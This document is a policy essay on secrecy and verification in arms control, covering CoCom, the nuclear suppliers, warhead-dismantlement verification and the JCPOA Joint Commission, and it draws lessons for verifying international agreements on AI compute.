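In its final report of January 1953, the panel warned that both sides would soon be able to destroy each other, regardless of which had more weapons. It urged the government to be candid with Americans about the arms race. President Eisenhower's staff drafted speeches on this theme, but his "Atoms for Peace" address that December became mainly an offer to share peaceful nuclear technology. The panel's call for candour was secret, but Oppenheimer published some of its ideas, without the figures, in a magazine article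 in 1953. Bundy published the report in 1982, and the State Department later included it in its printed records of American foreign policy.

### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in January 1950 after secret negotiations in 1949. Its members restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries. They were mostly the United States and its NATO allies, and Japan joined in 1953. They had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). They made decisions unanimously, and each government carried them out under its own laws.

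CoCom kept lists of munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered products with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members could sell some of these goods only with special permission, others in limited quantities, and others if they monitored how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 118 by July 1958.

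Delegates met once a week to consider exceptions. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those cases, but it was also the largest applicant, partly because its companies led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Companies may not have applied when they expected a refusal, so the low rejection rate does not prove that the controls were weak.

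CoCom kept its work secret mainly for political reasons. Anyone could largely reconstruct its industrial list from the control lists that member governments published. But West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would have to defend the embargo openly. The secrecy also made members suspicious of each other. French officials thought some countries blocked a sale until their own companies could make the same product. Foreign businesses suspected the same motive when Washington was slow to answer, although American officials were often just struggling with their own review process.

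The United States had strong leverage in the early years. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Members could claim a national interest and go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused, but they did so only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee.

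Companies caused a larger failure by deceiving their governments. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with advanced milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The exporters had described the equipment as a simpler model that they could legally sell.

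CoCom had no inspectors of its own. In late 1985, a Japanese former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to the committee. CoCom referred the matter to Tokyo, where officials accepted the company's denial. The case became public only in 1987, after American officials had pursued it. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and in 1988 the US Congress banned its products for three years. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed, because its submarines were already getting quieter when the machines arrived.

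CoCom became stricter after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when its members agreed to allow no exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies. But they could not control what countries outside CoCom sold. The CIA attributed the gradual loosening of CoCom's lists before 1980 partly to growing supplies from those countries and partly to the Soviets' increasing ability to make the goods themselves. Governments that restrict AI chips today face similar problems. CoCom closed in 1994, after the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed its main purpose.

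### The London suppliers

The governments that met in London in 1975 were competing for the same customers. Canada had supplied the reactor that produced plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany was arranging to sell Brazil reactors and technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and France was discussing plutonium plants with Pakistan and South Korea. If one supplier insisted on stricter terms, it could lose the sale to a rival.

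The suppliers had several reasons to meet in secret. France had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and did not want to appear to be joining an American campaign against its exports. Buyers would have learned from open meetings which supplier was most reluctant to tighten its terms. The suppliers also expected countries without a nuclear industry to object, and those countries did object when they learned of the group.

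Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons had promised not to acquire them. In return, all members had agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. The suppliers now asked for further assurances and urged restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium plants. Many developing countries saw this as a new condition imposed after they had signed. Their complaint was stronger because some suppliers had nuclear weapons themselves, and because India, whose test had caused the alarm, had never joined the treaty.

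The IAEA published the guidelines in 1978, which let buyers see the terms that fifteen suppliers had agreed to apply but still gave them no say in those terms. The suppliers then stopped meeting as a full group until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme prompted them to resume. In 1992 they adopted a rule requiring safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, which had not been part of the 1978 guidelines.

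France and West Germany stopped offering new plutonium plants in the late 1970s because of both the guidelines and American pressure. Pakistan found another way to make bomb material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a company in the Netherlands, took home designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought many of the parts separately from European firms. Some of these parts had ordinary industrial uses and were not on the suppliers' list.

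### Where AI is different

Pakistan still needed years of engineering work to use Khan's designs, whereas a thief who copied an AI model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. The owner might not notice the theft, because the original would still be in place. The staged disclosure of 1946 would therefore be harder to repeat with AI. The United States could explain some nuclear physics while keeping its bombs and factories, but giving another country a model's weights would give away most of its advantage at once.

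Advanced chips resemble uranium more closely because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. But they also have many ordinary uses, which was the problem CoCom had with computers. In 1977, computers made up 63% of the value of the exceptions it approved.

Ownership is also different. The American government owned the bomb plants in 1946 and could offer to transfer them, whereas private companies now own most advanced AI models and many of the data centres where they train them. An international AI authority modelled on the 1946 plan would require governments to buy or seize some of the world's most valuable businesses. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post on superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted controls may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. The history gives this view some support, since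 CoCom and the nuclear suppliers' controls came into operation and the 1946 plan did not.

Partial controls still work only if a technology spreads slowly enough for governments to update them. CoCom reviewed its lists every few years, but AI developers can publish a new training method in a day, and some release model weights for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded the weights, suppliers cannot recall the copies by agreeing to restrict them.

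Governments may also find it harder to agree on the danger. The world had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before the UN began its talks. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them.

The 1946 consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and thought a control agency would deserve confidence only if it could keep redrawing that line. But they could start from the fact that no one could make an atomic bomb without uranium. An AI agreement that limited computing power would have a less reliable starting point, because better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

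## How can a commission verify facts its members may not see?

Cold War arms treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites could count. Warheads are too small to see from space, and their designs are among a nuclear state's best-guarded secrets. In 1992 a CIA official told Congress that Russia had 30,000 warheads, give or take 5,000. When Washington and Moscow began to discuss how to check that each was dismantling its warheads, they needed a way to inspect objects that neither would let a foreigner see.

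In an American experiment, inspectors followed the dismantling of 40 real warheads and 32 fakes, and nobody hid anything from them. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, the official report concluded that such open access would reveal classified information.

### The talks that stopped in 1995

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to make nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible, and a joint working group began meeting that May. *U.S.-Russian Warhead Dismantlement Transparency* (Bukharin and Luongo, 1999) describes its plans. The two governments would exchange figures on their warheads, plutonium and enriched uranium, and confirm some of those figures with spot checks. They would track certain excess warheads by tagging and sealing their containers. Experts from each side would also examine containers of material from the other's dismantled warheads.

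In November 1994, the experts demonstrated at an American weapons laboratory that a narrow band of the gamma rays from plutonium was enough to show its grade and estimate a minimum mass. But the US Atomic Energy Act barred officials from exchanging classified nuclear information with Russia without a formal agreement to protect it. In their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* of May 1995, Clinton and Yeltsin promised to seek one "in the shortest possible time" and said that no information would be exchanged until the arrangements were in force.

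The two sides broadly agreed on how much protection the information needed, but negotiating the legal agreement was difficult and soon held up the rest of the work. In the autumn of 1995 the Russian government reviewed the talks internally and stopped them. American officials blamed Moscow, and the Jamestown Foundation reported that the two sides had made no progress on the agreement.

The missing agreement was only one cause. Participants and observers also blamed the approaching Russian presidential election, poor coordination between Russian ministries, the indifference of the atomic energy ministry, resistance from the security service, and a lack of steady attention from senior Americans. An agreement signed in 1994 would not have solved these problems, though it might have let the experts exchange some real data before their leaders lost interest. That December, the governments did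 reach a narrower deal on the safety and security of warheads, the *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information* (1994), as both sides had an obvious interest in preventing accidents.

After the official talks stopped, the weapons laboratories carried on quietly. Sandia in the United States and Chelyabinsk-70 in Russia began with a contract worth about $400,000 to study how inspectors might monitor the dismantling of warheads. They used hypothetical cases and models because real warheads were too sensitive. By 1998 the US Energy Department was spending $10 million a year on the programme. But Clinton and Yeltsin had endorsed warhead transparency at a summit in 1997, which brought the research to the attention of politicians and security officials. In November 1998 the Russian security services interrupted the work.

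American and Chinese delegates to an AI commission would probably need rules for protecting each other's information before they could exchange anything classified. Their governments could negotiate those rules while the technical work still used invented data.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The IAEA took on a related problem with Russia and the United States. The heads of the Russian atomic ministry, the US Energy Department and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in Vienna on 17 September 1996, as Nicholas (2023) recounts in *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*. The two countries had more weapons plutonium than they needed and wanted the IAEA to confirm that the surplus was real and never went back into bombs. Each government could choose what to submit but could not withdraw it later.

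Secrecy was partly a legal duty here, because the NPT forbids nuclear-armed states to help countries without nuclear weapons build them, and many IAEA inspectors come from such countries.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* how the three parties decided what to verify. They chose to accept plutonium that still had a secret shape or composition, without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. They could have accepted only plutonium that no longer had these secret features, but converting it all would have taken decades. Trying to prove that each item was a warhead or a particular part of one would have put far more secrets at risk.

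Their experts then reviewed every known way of measuring plutonium and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They therefore put the instruments behind an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three things the equipment would check: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than a minimum set for that facility.

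Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can recognise it and measure the ratio of two of its isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The parties counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. To find the mass, the machine also counted neutrons. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons that arrive together indicates how much plutonium-240 there is. In an invented example, the neutrons indicate 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays indicate a ratio of 15 to 1, so the container holds 2,250 grams of plutonium-239 and about 2.4 kilograms of plutonium altogether. If the minimum is 2 kilograms, the inspector sees a green light but none of these measurements.

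The parties have to fix the minimum mass in advance. An inspector who could change it at will could start in the middle of a 4-kilogram range and halve the remaining range with each test. After ten tests, the inspector would know the mass to within about 4 grams.

The host had to be sure that the machine would not store or transmit the secret measurements, and the IAEA had to be sure that its green light depended on what it measured. Reassuring one side tended to worry the other. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, Mayhew explains, the host would examine it using methods it would not disclose, and the agency would then have to make sure that nobody had tampered with it. If the host rejected the equipment, it might not explain why or even return it.

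By 2001, the plan was for the host country to build each machine and certify that it was safe from espionage (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). The IAEA would test the machine with plutonium samples, some of which should pass and others fail. This would catch a machine that passed every sample, but perhaps not one that could detect when it was being tested. The parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they had finished.

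The joint working group was optimistic when it said in its final report of 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out verification. A year earlier, Shea had said that the agency's most challenging task was confirming that the equipment was genuine. He still described this as unresolved at a 2014 seminar, reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014).

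The parties also never agreed on an official cost estimate or on who would pay, though they had an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year. They disagreed about when plutonium was beyond recovery. In parallel talks about disposing of it, some Americans considered it adequate to seal the plutonium in glass with radioactive waste, but Russian experts thought this would be too easy to undo.

Mayhew thinks the parties could have resolved these problems with more time, but Presidents Bush and Putin had less interest in the project than their predecessors. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new administrations chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Each country was then supposed to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but neither did. Neither government had promised to submit any material, and Mayhew points out that calling the project a feasibility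 study had made it easier to fund but also easier to abandon.

Russian and American scientists kept working on the prototype and demonstrated it to Russian security officials, who were satisfied. That resolved the host's fear of leaks, at least for Russia. The IAEA would still have had to convince itself that the machine's output was accurate.

### Cobalt in place of a bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify that another was dismantling its own. To avoid giving away secrets, they swapped roles for their first exercises. Norway played "Torland", which had ten bombs left and had promised to dismantle them, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", which had none. The bomb in the exercise contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the inspection of June 2009.

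The hosts searched the inspectors, gave them numbered notepads and pens, and read their notes before they left. The hosts also supplied all the equipment for the secure area and took the measurements themselves while the inspectors watched. To make the seals hard to replace, the inspectors added a dab of glitter glue. The glitter set in a random pattern, which the inspectors photographed and later compared with the seal.

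Seals peeled off the painted walls, inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts, and some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. But the jointly designed information barrier showed the right result all four times the teams used it, and both sides reported high confidence that they had met their obligations.

The inspectors could confirm that the same object had moved through the building from start to finish, but not that it had been a bomb at the start, a gap specialists call the initialisation problem. Their barrier could detect only the declared kind of radioactive material, so a country that wanted to keep its bombs could put some of that material in a box instead. Documents about the weapon's history helped a little, but the host had written them.

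The later version of the barrier measured real plutonium. The team tested it at a Scottish nuclear site in 2012 and against standard samples in 2014, and used the results to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still called it a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

### Proving that two warheads match

Inspectors can get around the initialisation problem by comparing each warhead with one they have good reason to think is real. They might pick that one at random from a missile on duty, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its missiles. But a normal comparison would need a detailed, extremely secret record of the real warhead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a comparison that never produces such a record.

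They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. If each cup holds 30 marbles, she secretly puts 70 in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both and learns only that the cups matched.

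If the cups held 30 and 40 marbles, Alice could prepare buckets with 70 and 60. She would escape detection only if Bob paired them as she hoped, which he would do half the time. Her chance of escaping detection over k rounds is (1/2)ᵏ, or about 3% after five rounds.

In the warhead test, the cups are warheads and the marbles are neutrons. A machine fires neutrons through each warhead at a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To hide this picture, the host preloads the detectors with its negative. If the agreed total is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 1,800 neutrons reach one detector, the host preloads that detector with 3,200. A matching warhead brings every detector to about 5,000, and the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which warhead, as Bob did with the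 buckets.

Random variation in the counts could still reveal information about the warhead. Such counts typically vary by about the square root of their size, which is 71 for 5,000 but only 42 for 1,800. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 each time, an inspector who saw many results could work out from their spread how many neutrons had come through the warhead. The preloaded count therefore has to vary at random too.

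This design avoids some of the distrust that troubled the Trilateral Initiative. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons make visible bubbles, so they need no electronics that could hide a program. The secret picture never appears if the host is honest, so a leaky instrument would have nothing secret to record. Part of the picture does appear if the host cheats, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

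Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea only in computer simulations. A team that included two of them later built a version and used it to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. In an inspection of real warheads, the host would also have to prepare and guard the detectors, and both sides would have to agree on where the reference warhead came from.

### Managed access

Inspectors can't rely on instruments alone, because someone also has to check that there is no back door. Managed access is a set of inspection rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets and still answer the inspector's question.

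The best-known rules are in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection anywhere on the other's territory, and the host must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may insist that inspectors test samples only for the presence or absence of certain chemicals, or that they see only a limited number of rooms, which they choose at random. But a host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

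Without that duty, a host could call everything secret. But governments have little experience of how it works in a serious dispute, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

In December 2010 the Norwegians took their turn as inspectors and visited a site belonging to Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory. The organisers told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The hosts would not show plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made, and the inspectors misunderstood what the building was for. Without this information the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. They left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

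Afterwards, the two governments recommended agreeing on detailed procedures before anyone visits a site, because a nervous host who has to improvise will refuse too much. They also suggested asking why each fact is classified. A host might be able to describe a building's alarm system to the inspectors and then change it, but it could not do the same with a warhead design. The hosts in 2009 had faced the risk that several harmless answers can together reveal a secret, and thought it safer to collect all the inspectors' requests before agreeing to any.

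### Six layers of evidence about AI

The nuclear inspectors wanted to know what was in a container, whereas AI inspectors would want to know what thousands of chips had been doing for months, without seeing the model, its training data or the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two jobs, which are to check that declared work follows the rules and that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence, called layers, for these jobs.

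| Layer | What the inspector learns | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Whether records made by the chip match the declared work | Some features are already common, but they are not secure enough against a state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs new analysis methods, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
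| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared jobs account for all the computing | Needs better models of power use and a computer that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever employees choose to report | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers that inspectors can compare for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever a state can find out by itself | Already exists |

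Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer could verify compliance if states built it fully, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. They also expect that states could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on earlier research and 18 interviews, and has not been formally peer reviewed. They outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet. The human layers are closer to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

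Scher and Thiergart describe a fairly discreet way to check where chips are. Servers around the world send signals to a chip and time its replies. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The inspector learns only the chip's rough location. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

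Network taps and power meters could be added to existing data centres, but each side would have to trust the devices. The host would worry that a tap was copying its model, and the inspector would worry that the host had altered the tap. The Trilateral Initiative faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Chip security features raise a similar problem, because neither Chinese nor American officials would have much reason to trust a feature designed by a company in the other country. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. The processor would compare a chip's memory with the declared work and sit in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

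Inspectors who repeated part of a declared job on a trusted computer would see only whether the result matched. But even honest repetitions can give slightly different results, because AI chips do many sums at once and small rounding errors depend on the order in which the sums are done. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a cheat can try to hide a violation within that margin. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem that a cheat could design code and data to pass this partial check while concealing a violation.

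Inspectors can verify some limits with hardly any access to secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a big model together. This should require only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to examine and monitor the hardware but would not need to see any code. This resembles managed access at a chemical plant, where the host can conceal its recipe as long as inspectors can confirm that the plant is not making weapons.

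The initialisation problem looks easier to solve for AI than for warheads. A computer can turn a model's weights into a short fingerprint, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters a single number. Two different models will practically never have the same hash. Inspectors can therefore hash a model during a safety test and later check whether the company is running the same model, without seeing the weights. They still need a trustworthy device to compute the hashes.

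### Checking a log by drawing lots

Inspectors could not repeat every job that a large data centre runs, so they would have to draw a sample. Suppose the host keeps a log of its jobs, and a share f of the records breaks the rule. The chance that a record drawn at random is honest is 1 − f, and the chance that n records in a row are honest is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of drawing at least one violation is therefore

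P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the records break the rule and the inspectors draw 300, they have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one violation. The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 records are enough for a log of a hundred thousand or of ten million. If only 0.1% of the records break the rule, the chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need to draw about 3,000 records to get back to 95%.

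The Trilateral Initiative used 1% as an informal benchmark for its sample sizes, because losing about that much of the monitored plutonium could signal a strategic change. The right share for AI would depend on the rule being verified, and 1% of a large country's computing power might be enough to train a dangerous model.

Inspectors would also have to decide whether to sample jobs or chip-hours. A forbidden training run could be one job among a million small ones, and a sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly miss it. If inspectors sampled chip-hours instead, a run that used 1% of the computing time would have a 1% chance of being picked in each draw. The host would have to hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log before the draw, so that it could not change records afterwards undetected. No sample can include work that the host left out of the log, which is why Baker and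 colleagues also want meters and intelligence.

False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose the check catches every violation but also flags 1% of honest records, perhaps because of rounding errors. An honest party with 300 sampled records will then trigger three alarms on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. A cheat whose log contains 1% violations will trigger about six on average, three real and three false. The inspectors cannot reliably tell the two parties apart, because both counts vary by chance. If they treated six or more alarms as proof, they would wrongly accuse an honest party in about 8% of inspections and miss the cheat in about 45%.

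Someone therefore has to investigate each alarm. A second test that also flagged 1% of honest records would leave about one false alarm in every 33 inspections, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. If an unusual type of chip triggers false alarms in both, the second test adds little. Inspectors may then have to look at the code or question the engineers who wrote it, so the few records that raise an alarm could expose more of the host's secrets than all the others.

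A commission has to keep alarms confidential. If every alarm became public, an honest government would face about three false accusations per inspection and would soon regret admitting inspectors. The commission could raise alarms privately as questions about an ambiguous situation, as the Standing Consultative Commission did, and decide later whether any of them indicated a violation.

### What outsiders can check

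A secret test can convince the inspectors without convincing anyone else. Bob believes Alice because he knows he chose the buckets at random. A film of the game would not convince a stranger, because he and Alice could have agreed on the choices beforehand. The same is true of the warhead test and of a sample from an AI log. A citizen who hears that the inspectors found no violations has to trust that they did not arrange the result with the host.

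Rival governments have little reason to help each other cheat, but they may both want to hide a failure. At a 2011 workshop held by Britain and Norway, delegates noted that host and inspectors both have an incentive to see an inspection system succeed, since failure reflects badly on the whole process. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors felt growing pressure to deliver what the two sides had agreed, because they expected other countries to scrutinise their conclusions. They also grew friendlier with their hosts as the work went on, and Britain and Norway warned that inspectors should keep some professional distance.

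Britain and Norway distinguished trust, which is a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Inspectors can have high confidence in a government they do not trust. Members of the public see none of the evidence, so they mostly have to decide whether to trust the inspectors.

Governments can let outsiders examine the verification method even when the facts stay secret. Britain and Norway planned to publish detailed reports on the design of their information barrier so that independent engineers could look for faults. An AI commission could publish its software, its sampling rule and the rate of false alarms in trials. It could also publish the fingerprint of a log, then use numbers from a public lottery to choose which records to inspect. Anyone could confirm that the host had not changed the log after the draw and that the inspectors had not picked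 the records themselves.

Some delegates in 2011 thought the world would believe that a state had dismantled its warheads only if countries without nuclear weapons helped verify it. Inspectors from several neutral countries would make collusion harder, because more people would have to keep quiet. But more people could also leak secrets, and the public would still have to take the inspectors' word for what was in the records.

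## Does secrecy cost an agreement its legitimacy?

Inspectors can check whether a rival is keeping its word, but an agreement also depends on people who will never see the evidence. Those people consider it legitimate if they accept that the negotiators had the right to make it, even if they dislike some of its terms.

A legislature may have to approve an agreement, change the law or pay for inspectors. Its members need to know what the agreement says and about any later decision that changes its meaning, but they often don't need a record of who offered what. The public bears the risk if the agreement fails, so people need to know what their government has promised, why, and whom to blame for a failure. Governments outside the talks want a say in rules that will affect them, or at least notice of them. If they cannot read the rules, they may assume the worst, as buyers did when they suspected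 the London nuclear suppliers of running a cartel.

### The Iran deal's Joint Commission

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran could keep up to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which is reactor fuel but can be enriched further for a bomb. It could also keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which is used in some reactors that produce plutonium. The parties published the deal and set up a Joint Commission to settle questions about carrying it out.

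*JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service, sets out the commission's rules. The members met every three months and took nearly all their decisions by consensus. Their work was confidential "unless the Joint Commission decides otherwise", so any one government could keep a decision from the public.

Albright and Stricker (2016), of the Washington think tank the Institute for Science and International Security, reported in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* that the commission had secretly exempted Iran from some of the limits before sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016. By their account, the commission had agreed not to count some low-enriched uranium in waste toward the limits. It had also let Iran keep 19 large hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material and could be misused to separate small amounts of plutonium. Iran could also store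 surplus heavy water in Oman, under its own control, before it had found a buyer. A senior official told them that without the exemptions some of Iran's facilities would have broken the limits on the first day. They did not name their sources, and Reuters could not independently confirm the story (*US, others agreed secret exemptions for Iran*, 2016).

The State Department's spokesman, John Kirby, answered questions the same day, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *State Department Spokesperson John Kirby Addresses ISIS Report on JCPOA Exemptions* (2016). He said that the commission had not loosened Iran's commitments, that the deal itself made its work confidential, and that the administration had briefed Congress. Reporters kept asking whether there had been any "exemptions". Kirby would not say, though he ruled out "exceptions" that would help Iran make a bomb quickly. He also said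 that the limit applied to "usable" uranium, but a reporter read out the clause, which did not contain that word. Kirby was vouching for decisions he had not seen, since he said at one point that he was not privy to the commission's work.

On 23 December the IAEA circulated eight of the commission's documents at the request of Federica Mogherini, the EU foreign policy chief and the commission's coordinator. The IAEA's cover note is *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). Iran posted seven documents on its foreign ministry's website to prevent "baseless reports" in the Western media, according to IRNA's *Iran publishes Joint Commission of the JCPOA resolutions* (2016).

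The documents confirmed much of what Albright and Stricker had reported. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Decision of the Joint Commission* (2016) lists hot cells in groups of two, three, six and eight, for a total of 19. Their listed dimensions imply volumes of about 9 to 47 cubic metres each, above the normal limit of 6.

### The decisions and their concealment

The decision on hot cells was the easiest to defend. The published deal allowed larger cells if the commission approved them. The commission approved these only for work such as producing medical isotopes, subject to continuing IAEA checks. The governments could have announced all this in January 2016 without revealing anything that would help a bomb-maker.

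The uranium in waste was more awkward, because the deal's limit covered uranium hexafluoride "or the equivalent in different chemical forms" and made no general exception for waste. RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016) reports that the commission declared this uranium "unrecoverable", so it no longer counted towards the limit. In Albright and Stricker's *In Response to Reactions over our JCPOA Exemptions Paper*, a former IAEA official estimates that the amount could exceed 100 kilograms, or a third of the permitted stock. The immediate danger was probably small, since a bomb requires roughly a tonne of such uranium and recovering it from sludge would take extra work. But the commission had decided what the limit meant, and outsiders could not judge its technical reasons without seeing them.

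The JCPOA Joint Commission's decision on heavy water (2016) let Iran hold the surplus abroad "in anticipation of the expeditious sale". Critics had a more substantial objection to this decision, which was that Iran could keep producing heavy water without first finding a customer. That weakened the limit whether or not the decision was secret.

Most of the avoidable damage nevertheless seems to have come from concealment. Bauer and Clawson (2017), in *More Information Is Needed to Evaluate Implementation of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, accept that one could call the concessions minor and justifiable, but say that hiding them made them look suspicious. The handling of an actual breach supports their view. In February 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water rose above the limit, to 130.9 tonnes. Rauf recounts in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran* that the IAEA reported this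 within days, along with the shipment that brought the stock back under the limit. When reporters raised the episode in September, Kirby could simply explain what had happened, whereas he had far more trouble with decisions that he said broke no rules.

Publicity would not have won over everyone. Majorities in both houses of Congress had opposed the deal in September 2015, before the commission had decided anything. When President Trump withdrew from it in 2018, he mainly attacked its expiry dates, its omission of missiles and Iran's conduct in the region. There may also have been a reason for secrecy in the weeks before sanctions relief began, when opponents in Washington or Tehran could have used any technical compromise to stop the deal. That reason had largely gone by the end of January, but the governments waited another eleven months to publish, until well after the leak.

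### The missing SALT I understandings

Congress had a similar quarrel with the executive in June 1974, days before President Nixon left for a summit in Moscow. In 1972 it had approved the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 missile launchers on submarines and the United States up to 710. Senator Henry Jackson charged that unpublished understandings had raised the Soviet limit to 1,020 and lowered the American limit to 656, a shift of 124 launchers in the Soviet Union's favour.

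Henry Kissinger denied that he had made a secret deal. He said one understanding settled how to count missiles on old diesel submarines, closing a loophole the Soviets might otherwise have used. The American figure of 656 launchers reflected existing plans. The United States had 41 missile submarines with 16 launchers each and did not intend to build more before the agreement expired in 1977.

Kissinger probably had the better case on the military substance, because the assurance did not take any planned submarines from the US Navy. But Congress had voted on an agreement that gave the United States an option to have 710 launchers, and a promise not to use that option was one of the concessions the United States made for it. Jackson, who already thought the terms too generous to Moscow, could also use the omission to cast doubt on the next agreement.

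### What Congress must now receive

Congress passed the Case Act in August 1972, after senators discovered secret commitments to several foreign governments. The law, now called the Case-Zablocki Act, originally required the State Department to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. It did not cover non-binding promises such as the JCPOA, so Congress passed a special law in 2015 to obtain that deal and its side agreements.

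An amendment that took effect in September 2023 closed part of this gap. Every month the State Department must now send new agreements, with an explanation of their legal basis, to the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees. It must also send any non-binding instrument that "could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact" on American foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either committee requests in writing. The department generally has 120 days to publish the texts, except for classified ones, which it sends to Congress in a classified annex that members and cleared staff can read under security rules.

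The rule on non-binding instruments leaves out those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The government might therefore have to report an AI understanding negotiated by the Treasury but not a similar one between intelligence services.

It is also unclear how the Act would apply to a joint commission's later decisions. Officials could call these interpretations of an agreement Congress already has, much as Kirby called the Joint Commission's decisions "guidance". A reporter pointed out to him that a judge cannot rewrite a law either, but can greatly affect how officials apply it.

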